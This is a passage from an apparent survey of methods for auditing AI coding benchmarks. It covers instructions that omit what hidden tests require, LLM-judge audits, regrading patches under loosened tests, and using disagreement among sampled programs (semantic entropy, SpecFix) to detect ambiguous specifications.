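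This comparison could exaggerate the effect, since code that introduces new names may also be harder to write. Ding therefore removed a single hidden name from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled, so none could run, as in the pylint task. The number of tests lost also depends on the scoring software, because a scorer that compiled each test separately would lose only the tests that use the name.

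Removing the affected tests hardly changed the agents' ranking, although it shifted scores within individual projects. The affected tests favour agents that reproduce the names the original developers chose.

In four other benchmarks, the share of affected tasks seems to depend on who wrote the instructions and why. At least a third of tasks are affected when the instructions are release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none are when people screened the tasks or wrote them to fit the tests.

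Names and paths are the easiest unstated requirements to trace. Behaviour that the instruction leaves open is probably harder to catch with this kind of audit. For example, a test for the duplicates task that expects [3, 1, 2] contains no unfamiliar name, so a reader will notice that it is too strict only if they realise that [1, 2, 3] is also acceptable.

### Reading the instruction against the tests

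A language model can do that reading. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 examines each task with a rubric that has three categories:

| Category | Question for the auditor | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Does it contain everything needed to know what counts as correct? | It calls for sorted records, but the tests accept only descending order by a second column that it never names |
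| Environment | Does the computer set up for the task have what the instruction assumes? | The instruction relies on a tool that is not installed |
| Evaluation | Do the tests accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones? | A correct program fails because it prints no line break at the end |

The agent rates each fault as minor (1) if someone with enough expertise could work around it, or major (2) if it makes the task unsolvable. It must also cite the files that show the fault and propose a fix. Across 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, it found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks.

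Like OpenAI's categories, these overlap. The sorting task could also belong under evaluation, because its tests reject a valid order.

The researchers tested the method against repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed independently. The agent found 14 of the 21 faults, which made up 58.3% of its 24 findings. The other 10 could still be correct, because the maintainers had not looked for every fault. The researchers also checked 11 findings on seven tasks outside the maintainers' list and confirmed 8 under a strict standard. In this comparison, the agent could read records of earlier attempts at the tasks. It did not have such records in the audit of 168 benchmarks, and the researchers found that it detects fewer faults without them.

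Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, look for only one kind of fault: tests that require more than the instruction does. They describe developers who know the project and have read the instruction, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. They then ask whether every correct fix these developers might reasonably write would pass the tests.

Two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answer this question separately. Each lists what the tests require and marks every item as stated, settled by convention or open. For each open item, it describes a reasonable fix that would fail, or explains why there is none. It then rates the task from 1 to 4. Ratings of 1 and 2 mean every reasonable fix passes. A 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as one wording of a message, and a 4 means they check how the fix works internally. The method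 flags a task only if both judges give it at least a 3.

In one flagged Django task, a date field crashes if a request contains an extremely large year. The hidden test requires the code to return exactly "0-0-0", a value the issue doesn't mention. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges on tasks that people had already assessed. Some were SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified and whose tests all three reviewers had rated as likely to reject valid solutions. Others were SWE-bench Pro tasks that another team had repaired because of strict tests. The comparison tasks had tests that all three reviewers had approved, and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved them, with differing patches. Aggarwal and Hu developed the prompt on 138 tasks and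 measured its accuracy on another 206. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with strict tests (89%) and 4 of the 94 comparison tasks (4%).

In each of the four false flags, the judges had correctly found a detail that the tests require and the instruction leaves open, such as the order of a list. Nearly all the top submissions had chosen the expected option anyway. These tests are strict by Aggarwal and Hu's definition, but they rarely lower a model's score.

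Applied to whole benchmarks, the method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). These totals depend on how the judges handle borderline tasks, and the validation used only clear cases. If f is the share of tasks flagged, r the share of strict tasks that the judges detect and e the share of sound tasks that they flag by mistake, the true share of strict tasks is

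(f − e) / (r − e)

With the measured error rates, this gives 22.5% for SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as the share the judges flagged. If the judges wrongly flagged 15% of ordinary sound tasks instead of 4%, the true share would be only 11%. The judges also agreed less on the full benchmarks (a kappa of about 0.6) than on the validation tasks (0.82), which would make sense if borderline tasks are harder to judge.

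The judges can't see the project's code, so they may flag a detail that a convention in the code would settle. They can also flag a detail that common knowledge would settle. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, recalls a judge model that marked an instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person is shorter than three metres.

Verdicts can also change with the procedure. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes 57 coding failures that a model auditor missed in all 20 of its readings. In one classification, the researchers began by asking whether the visible tests covered the failing input, and attributed 46 of the failures to gaps in those tests. In a second, they began by asking whether the written specification determines the expected result, and two raters agreed that it doesn't in 44 of the 57 cases. The definitions and the raters also changed, so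 the order of the questions may not explain the difference. Many of the cases probably fit both descriptions, since unusual inputs missing from the tests are often missing from the specification too.

### Loosening the tests and grading again

Aggarwal and Hu then checked their flags by running code. For 108 of the 117 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions included patches that failed only the tests for the new behaviour, 2,186 patches in total. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests of these tasks to accept other reasonable fixes, without seeing any of the patches. It could leave the tests unchanged if it judged them fair.

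A new version was valid only if the unrepaired project still failed at least one test, the original fix passed them all, and patches that had solved the task before still solved it. Opus produced valid versions for 93 of the 108 tasks and declined the other 15. Under the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, even if the test was fair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore repeated the procedure on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and also without showing Opus the judges' findings.

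| Tasks | Instructions to Opus | Tasks with valid new tests | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Use the judges' findings, or decline | 93 | 61% of 2,186 |
| 108 flagged | Work without the findings, or decline | 82 | 49% of 2,186 |
| 79 not flagged | Loosen one requirement in any case | 76 | 29% of 417 |
| 79 not flagged | Work without the findings, or decline | 0 | 0% of 417 |

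The third row shows how many patches pass after unnecessary loosening. Five tasks account for 96 of its 120 newly passing patches. Aggarwal and Hu read some of these patches and found that, in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests are stricter overall. The contrast between the second and fourth rows is not fully independent evidence, because Opus had also been one of the two judges and may have repeated its own verdicts.

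The three checks don't stop Opus from loosening a test too far. In one pylint task, the new test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, so a patch that returns the wrong path `/tmp/pylint` would pass. The 1,331 patches are about 35% of all failed patches from the 30 submissions, whereas METR's maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues they checked. The samples differ, but a maintainer would probably reject some of the 1,331.

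If all 1,331 counted as correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. Ding's ranking was more stable, perhaps because removing a test applies to every agent, while regrading patches helps only agents that come close to a valid solution. Small gaps between the top submissions would also make their order easy to change.

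The same approach works for repairing one test at a time. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, had a task with two possible ways of storing text. The original tests required the program to convert one form into the other, which the instruction did not specify. After the researchers removed this requirement, three patches by a Claude Opus model passed unchanged.

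### What most models leave out

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead with patches that passed their benchmark's tests. An audit agent breaks the instruction into separate requirements and writes new tests for any that the patch seems to violate. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second agent, judging by the instruction alone, then rejects tests for behaviour that was not requested. This method flagged 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches from five benchmarks as violating a requirement. Counting those patches as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

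Some of the new tests check behaviour that the instruction only implies. A patch may fail such a test because the model made a mistake or because the instruction is faulty. To decide which, Yao and colleagues call a requirement ambiguous if the instruction omits it and most of the models with passing runs leave it out. In that case, they report a fault in the instruction and let the patch keep its pass. The rule flagged 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote the tasks by hand and took particular care to avoid weak tests.

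One of the ambiguous requirements concerns a program that counts lines of code. Users can choose an output format and a file by typing them separated by a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The instruction doesn't specify how to handle a file name that also contains a colon. The reference solution handles such names because it splits the text only at the first colon, but many of the models' patches don't handle them.

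When several models leave out the same requirement, that is evidence that the instruction doesn't state it clearly, because several competent readers should rarely all miss a clear requirement. Suppose a model overlooks a clear requirement 20% of the time and an unclear one 70% of the time. If six models make independent errors, all six are 3.5⁶, or about 1,800, times as likely to leave out an unclear requirement as a clear one.

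But models learn from much of the same public code, so their errors are not independent. In the extreme case, all six have the same habit, so they provide no more evidence than one model and the ratio is only 3.5. All six could then easily misinterpret a requirement that any careful developer would have understood.

Another DeepSWE task shows what such a mistake might look like. It adds a way to assign values to a list in reverse order, so `a[::-1] = a` should turn [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1]. One patch copied the values one by one within the same list and overwrote the 3 before reading it, which would give [1, 2, 1]. The official tests missed this because they only assigned values from a separate list. Most programmers would call this a bug even if every model had it, so the instruction doesn't need to mention the case. To use a majority rule, someone must first make a sensible decision about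 what the instruction implies, and only then count the models.

The rule can also err in the other direction, by counting a model as wrong for making a reasonable choice when most other models happened to guess an unstated detail. Since the rule applies only to patches that passed the official tests, it can't find official tests that reject correct patches. Yao and colleagues assume that the official tests check nothing beyond the instruction. Ding, and Aggarwal and Hu, set out to test that assumption.

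Bercovich gives similar advice to people who write tasks for Terminal-Bench. If several agents fail with the same wrong answer, the task writer should read their attempts closely. Such agreement is sometimes fine, but "it's usually fishy".

### Supplying the missing detail

A more direct test is to add the disputed detail to the instruction and run the model again. If the model now succeeds, it had the skill and lacked only the information, but if it still fails, the missing detail was not the only problem. The repaired tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and the exact descriptions of BIRD queries are both examples of this approach.

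Bercovich recommends this when an author and a reviewer can't agree whether a task is underspecified. He writes that some authors start with an instruction that works and delete words until the model fails, which makes the task harder only by withholding information. If restoring one sentence turns a very hard task into a very easy one, he considers the task weak because it was only "testing a one-sentence fact the agent didn't know", even if the author was right that experts would know the detail.

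However, a gain doesn't prove that the instruction was unclear. Suppose a task asks for the median of a list, and a model forgets that a list of even length has two middle numbers. Adding "average the two middle numbers if the length is even" would fix the program, but only by supplying a step the model should have known. The original instruction was clear, since the median has a standard definition. Adding the name `get_annotation` to the pylint task that OpenAI described would produce the same gain, but in that task even a highly skilled model could not have worked out the name from the instruction.

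To tell these cases apart, someone has to decide whether a competent developer could have worked out the detail. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) rates this on a scale from 0 to 3, according to whether an agent could recover the detail without the reference solution. It also compares ways of choosing hints for five benchmarks, aiming to reveal the names that the tests need while leaving the design to the agent. Longtail-SWE's auditors faced the opposite problem, instructions that gave too much away, and blanked out 113 implementation hints in 56 of its 202 tasks.

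A control group would help here too, as it did for the loosened tests. If adding the missing detail to disputed tasks raises the success rate by 50 points, and adding an equally detailed hint to clear tasks raises it by 20, about 30 points of the gain on disputed tasks could plausibly come from clarifying the instructions.

*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the repair test to descriptions of research methods. Each of its 660 descriptions omits one detail needed to write the program, or states it ambiguously or inconsistently. Of these problems, 163 came from real reproducibility reports or GitHub issues, and the researchers created the other 497 by altering complete descriptions. Each case includes the correct detail and the evidence for it.

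When Ma and colleagues supplied the correct detail, the share of descriptions ready to implement rose from 14% to 98%. They call a description ready if a competent programmer could build the intended method without making unsupported assumptions about its core. The gain is this large in good part because every description in the benchmark has exactly one known gap, which the added detail fills. An ordinary failed task may have several gaps or none, and nobody knows in advance where they are.

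Finding the gap was also the hardest part for the models. The best of the 13 models identified it in only 9.6% of the real cases. When told where the gap was, the best model proposed a useful question or a useful place to look in 80.6% of them. The repair test therefore needs another method or a person to suggest which detail to add.

### Tasks that nobody solved

When no model solves a task and reviewers find nothing missing from the instruction, the task may be difficult or the reviewers may have overlooked something. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had to decide which was true hundreds of times in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent works through each chain, building on its own earlier code, and hidden tests check its work on every request. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the instructions from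 the developers' tests, so it could easily have left out something the tests require.

To check the instructions, Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt every request, starting from the developers' own code and without seeing the tests. The models solved 78% of the requests between them. Cuadron and Gupta then examined the rest for behaviour that the tests require but the instructions omit. They rewrote some of the instructions and kept 575 requests that neither model had ever solved, which they classed as "hard but fair".

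In a later review, models from three families compared every instruction with its hidden tests and rewrote it until all three accepted the same text. This changed 22.7% of the instructions, which suggests that the earlier "fair" labels were not very reliable, though some changes may have been unnecessary because a single objection was enough to prompt a rewrite. The models could also see the tests, and a requirement can seem obvious once the expected result is known. Cuadron and Gupta have not yet compared the models' verdicts with labels from people.

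The agents' results provide a separate check. For 84% of the chains, at least one of the ten agents completed the chain on its first attempt, meaning its final code passed every hidden test. Those chains can't contain an impossible request, so any impossible requests must be in the remaining 16%, or about 45 chains. One in each would explain why no agent completed them, and would make up only 0.8% of the 5,600 requests. Impossible requests must therefore be rare, unless many of them are in the same few chains.

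This check doesn't detect requirements that an agent can satisfy by guessing. If half the agents guess an unstated name correctly, the chain counts as possible, and the other half still fail for a reason unrelated to skill. These failures lower the absolute scores, which range from 39% to 67% of chains completed. They matter less for comparisons that use the same request twice. Cuadron and Gupta found that a request fails 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the agent's earlier code is broken than when it starts from the developers' code. Both cases use the same instruction, so an omission in it would usually affect both.

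Unstated names could still contribute to that difference. If an agent chooses a different name from the developers in one request, the tests for a later request may call the developers' name. That name exists in the developers' code but not in the agent's, so leaving it out of one instruction can cause a second failure that looks like the agent's own mistake.

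## Using disagreement among generated programs to detect an unclear instruction

Yao and colleagues looked for unclear requirements by comparing what several models leave out. Comparing many programs that one model writes for the same instruction can also provide evidence. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) runs these programs on the same inputs and groups those that return the same outputs. It treats the instruction as ambiguous only if there is more than one group. It then gives the model one program from each group and has it write questions for the user.

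Checking generated programs for disagreement requires neither hidden tests nor a reference program, so benchmark authors could do it before releasing a task. It works only if the outputs of a model's programs differ mainly when the instruction is unclear.

### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose a model writes ten programs for "remove the duplicates". Five keep the first copy of each number and five sort the distinct numbers. The input [3, 1, 3, 2] separates them into these two groups.

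Semantic entropy measures how widely the programs are spread over the groups. If pᵢ is the share of programs in group i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

For two groups of five, the entropy is −(0.5 · log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 · log₂ 0.5) = 1. For groups of nine and one, it is −(0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1) = 0.47.

| Groups among ten programs | Entropy | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
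| 10 | 0 | The instruction is clear, or the model always makes the same choice |
| 9 and 1 | 0.47 | One program has a bug, or follows a rarer interpretation |
| 5 and 5 | 1 | The instruction has two interpretations |
| 5 and five groups of 1 | 2.16 | The task is hard and half the programs have different bugs |

*ClarifyGPT* flags any entropy above 0, so it treats the last three rows alike. A higher threshold would ignore the single odd program, but any threshold that flags the even split would also flag the last row, which has higher entropy. The size of the second-largest group is therefore a better sign of a second interpretation than entropy is, although small groups can matter too.

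### How SpecFix rewrites an instruction

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpecFix, a tool that uses groups of generated programs to rewrite the instruction. The model first extracts any input-output examples from the instruction, then writes 20 programs and a set of test inputs. SpecFix groups the programs by their outputs on those inputs and calculates each group's example consistency, the share of the extracted examples that its programs get right.

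One HumanEval task asks for a function that encodes a message. The description says that it "swaps case of all letters, replaces all vowels" with the letter two places later in the alphabet. DeepSeek-V3's 20 programs formed two groups:

| What the programs do | Programs | Result for "test" | Examples passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the case of every letter, then replace the vowels | 2 | TGST | 2 of 2 |
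| Replace the vowels and swap the case of the consonants only | 18 | TgST | 0 of 2 |

If at least one group passes all the examples, SpecFix selects the largest such group and rejects the others. Here it selects the group of two. If no group passes, the model repairs a program from the largest group until that program passes. The model had to do this for a task about the surface area of a square pyramid with a given "height". All 20 programs used the vertical height, but the example fits only the slant height, which is measured along a sloping face.

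The model then receives the selected and rejected programs with their outputs, and changes the description slightly to favour the selected behaviour. For the encoding task, it started a new sentence with "Additionally" to show that the vowel replacement comes after the case swap. After this change, all of DeepSeek-V3's programs were correct. SpecFix samples new programs after each change and can repeat the process, normally up to three times. The algorithm printed in the paper keeps a change only if example consistency rises and entropy falls. The pyramid programs already had an entropy of 0, which could not fall further, so the tool presumably applies a looser rule.

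### What the rewriting achieved

Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, all from 2024. The table shows results averaged over the four models. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems, and they used 175 of them.

| Benchmark | Descriptions changed | Programs correct before | Programs correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 29% | 84% | 89% |
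| MBPP+ | 25% | 78% | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench | 77% | 32% | 36% |

Overall, SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions, and the success rate on those rose by a relative 30.9%, or about 11 percentage points. For the complete benchmarks, Jia and colleagues report a gain of 4.09 points, although the scores they list for the individual models give an average gain of 3.7.

The examples helped SpecFix more than the disagreement did. SpecFix scored 2.2 points lower without example consistency and 0.9 points lower without entropy. In the encoding task, the examples already rule out what the 18 programs do. If the examples count as part of the instruction, those programs fail because the model made a mistake, and SpecFix only made a clear instruction easier to follow.

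When the examples don't separate the groups, SpecFix selects the largest one, so it rewrites the instruction to fit the interpretation the model generates most often. Most harmful changes came from this rule. Jia and colleagues also tried letting a user choose between two programs when no group was clearly the largest, which was necessary for 10.8% of the changes. They used hidden tests to simulate the user's choice, and the share of harmful changes fell from 3.2% to 1.6%.

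A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), reports the outcomes of 389 rewritten descriptions for three of the models. Entropy fell for about 80% of the descriptions, but the success rate rose for only 32% and fell for 11%. Some of the rest may have had no room for improvement.

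The rewritten descriptions also helped models that had not written them, by 10.48% on average, which suggests that some of the problems were in the original text. But when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the MBPP+ descriptions, all three other models did worse.

### Disagreement from a weak model

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, warn against treating a model's uncertainty as ambiguity in the task. They call a task ambiguous if its stated requirements allow solutions that the person who set it would not accept. Ambiguity in this sense doesn't depend on any model. Even when a task is clear, a model can write programs that behave differently from one another because it makes things up or because the task is too hard for it.

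The LiveCodeBench results fit this objection. Contest authors have good reason to word their problems precisely, yet SpecFix changed 77% of the problem descriptions. Entropy on the original descriptions was 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 on the other benchmarks. The models solved only about a third of the LiveCodeBench problems, so difficulty is a more plausible explanation for these results than widespread ambiguity.

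Yang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing each model on clear and ambiguous versions of the same tasks. CodeLlama, a 2023 model, wrote correct programs only 6% of the time for clear tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python functions. When the instruction was clear, 50.1% of pairs of its programs had different test results, compared with 47.6% when it was ambiguous, so disagreement among its programs did not help detect unclear wording. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which solved 69% of the clear HumanEval tasks, the share of pairs with different results rose from 5.7% to 22.1% when the instruction became ambiguous.

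A clear task can even produce two sizeable groups. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write formal specifications, logical formulas that determine the allowed outputs for each input. One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task. The largest group had eight specifications and was wrong because it allowed −1 for every list, while the correct group had five.

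Kobalczyk and colleagues also sample programs, but use them to choose a question for the user. If all the sampled programs are equally likely to be what the user wants, the best yes-or-no question divides them in half. Asking whether to sort the numbers would provide 1 bit of information if the ten programs for removing duplicates are split evenly, and 0.47 bits if they are split nine to one. Entropy can therefore measure how useful a question would be even when it can't prove that the instruction is ambiguous.

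### Agreement on one interpretation

Checking for disagreement can also miss an unclear instruction, because a model may settle an open choice the same way every time. Models often do this with ambiguous database questions, returning only one interpretation. Richter and Papadakis measured how often it happens on versions of MBPP+ that other researchers had deliberately made unclear, sampling ten programs per description. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all ten programs behaved identically for 60% of the ambiguous descriptions, 66% of the incomplete ones and 65% of the contradictory ones. Across the three models tested, the figures ranged from 50% to 73%, so a rule that flags any disagreement would have missed at least half of the unclear descriptions.

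Sampling more programs helps to some extent. If a model follows a second interpretation 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none of 10 independent programs follows it, and a 12% chance with 20. If the model follows it only 1% of the time, it takes about 300 programs per task to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP+ tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the model never follows the second interpretation, sampling more programs won't reveal it.

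SpecFix can use examples to catch some of these cases. One description asks for a function that removes connections from a list if they "repeat". As in the duplicates task, this could mean removing every copy or keeping the first one. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept the first copy, so the entropy was 0 and the description would have counted as clear under *ClarifyGPT*'s rule. SpecFix detected the problem only because all 20 programs failed the example in the description, which shows a list with every copy removed.

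Richter and Papadakis also simulated *ClarifyGPT*'s conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. A second model, which was given the intended program, answered the questions. On the ambiguous MBPP+ descriptions, the questions raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, well below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. In 23% of the tasks, GPT-4.1-mini returned a wrong program without generating any questions.

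Even when the model generates a clarifying question, the question covers only differences among the model's own programs. In the MBPP task about the maximum of a mixed list, suppose every program includes decimals as well as integers, but the programs treat an empty list differently. The question will then be about the empty list and not the decimals.

### HumanEval/154 and the empty word

A program for HumanEval/154 takes two words and checks whether the second word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first. The rotations of "abc" are "bca" and "cab". The description doesn't specify what to return if the second word is empty. Python treats the empty string as part of every string, which suggests returning true. But a program that builds one rotation for each letter would have no rotations to check, so it could reasonably return false.

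Dai and colleagues found this gap while testing a way to make a model less likely to repeat its mistakes. The model first writes several formal specifications directly. An algorithm cuts these formulas into fragments and builds two new languages from them, choosing the cuts so that a formula has a different structure in each language. The model then writes the specification again in both languages, and the method accepts it only if a logic solver proves the two versions equivalent.

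The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-Flash. The entropy values are calculated from the group sizes.

| How the model wrote the specifications | Valid specifications | Group sizes | Entropy | Largest group's result for "abc" and an empty word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 22 of 30 | 13, 2 and seven groups of 1 | 2.18 | True |
| In one new language | 10 | 8, 1 and 1 | 0.92 | False |
| In the other new language | 10 | 10 | 0 | True |

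The benchmark's reference returns true for the empty word. Among the direct specifications, the group that requires false has only two members and is easy to mistake for noise. Seven specifications that each form their own group account for 1.42 of the 2.18 bits of entropy, so the entropy mostly reflects scattered answers. In the new languages, the two largest groups contradict each other, even though entropy falls, which would normally suggest a clearer task. Comparing these two groups shows that they disagree on the empty word.

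SpecFix had also flagged this task as ambiguous with every model, as it did 19 others. That supports the diagnosis, but the programs may have differed over something other than the empty word, and the two papers share some authors. Dai and colleagues found the case while reading through their results, so we can't infer from it how often a conflict between the languages reveals a choice the instruction leaves open. Using two languages also reduces shared mistakes only slightly. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications were equivalent in 25.2% of pairs written directly and 21.9% of pairs from the two languages.

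### Comparison with human judgement

People are much slower than these methods. Yang and colleagues' experts spent over 246 hours checking and revising 1,312 ambiguous descriptions, or about 11 minutes each. SpecFix took 37 seconds per description.

The accuracy of the disagreement signal is harder to establish. Yang and colleagues, like Richter and Papadakis, used unclear descriptions that experts had checked, but neither study reports precision and recall for a rule based on disagreement. Their results and those of Jia and colleagues allow a rough estimate for MBPP+. With ten programs, the rule would flag 27% to 50% of the deliberately unclear descriptions. Jia and colleagues adapted *ClarifyGPT* to rewrite descriptions automatically. Their version used 20 programs and changed 13% to 31% of the original descriptions. The models and test inputs also differed, so the two ranges are only roughly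 comparable.

Suppose the rule flags 40% of unclear instructions and 20% of clear ones. If one instruction in ten is unclear, only 18% of the flags will be correct (0.04 / 0.22). The true precision may be higher, because some of the original descriptions are also unclear and flagging those is correct.

Asking a model directly whether a description is ambiguous worked poorly with the models of 2023 and 2024. Claude 3.5 recognised 97% of the HumanEval descriptions that Yang and colleagues had given an ambiguous word, but its precision was 50.8%. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous descriptions, it therefore also flagged about 94% of the clear ones. When Jia and colleagues prompted models to rewrite any ambiguous description, GPT-4o changed 82.5% of the MBPP+ descriptions and GPT-4o-mini changed 31.3%. GPT-4o's success rate fell by about two points.

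A person can combine the two approaches by checking whether the instruction settles the result for an input on which the groups disagree. For HumanEval/154, the reviewer only has to decide whether "abc" and an empty word should give true or false. If the text doesn't settle this, the task has an open choice. If it does, at least one group contains a model error. This is much easier than searching a description for every gap, but reviewers still have to read the text for choices that the model always makes the same way.
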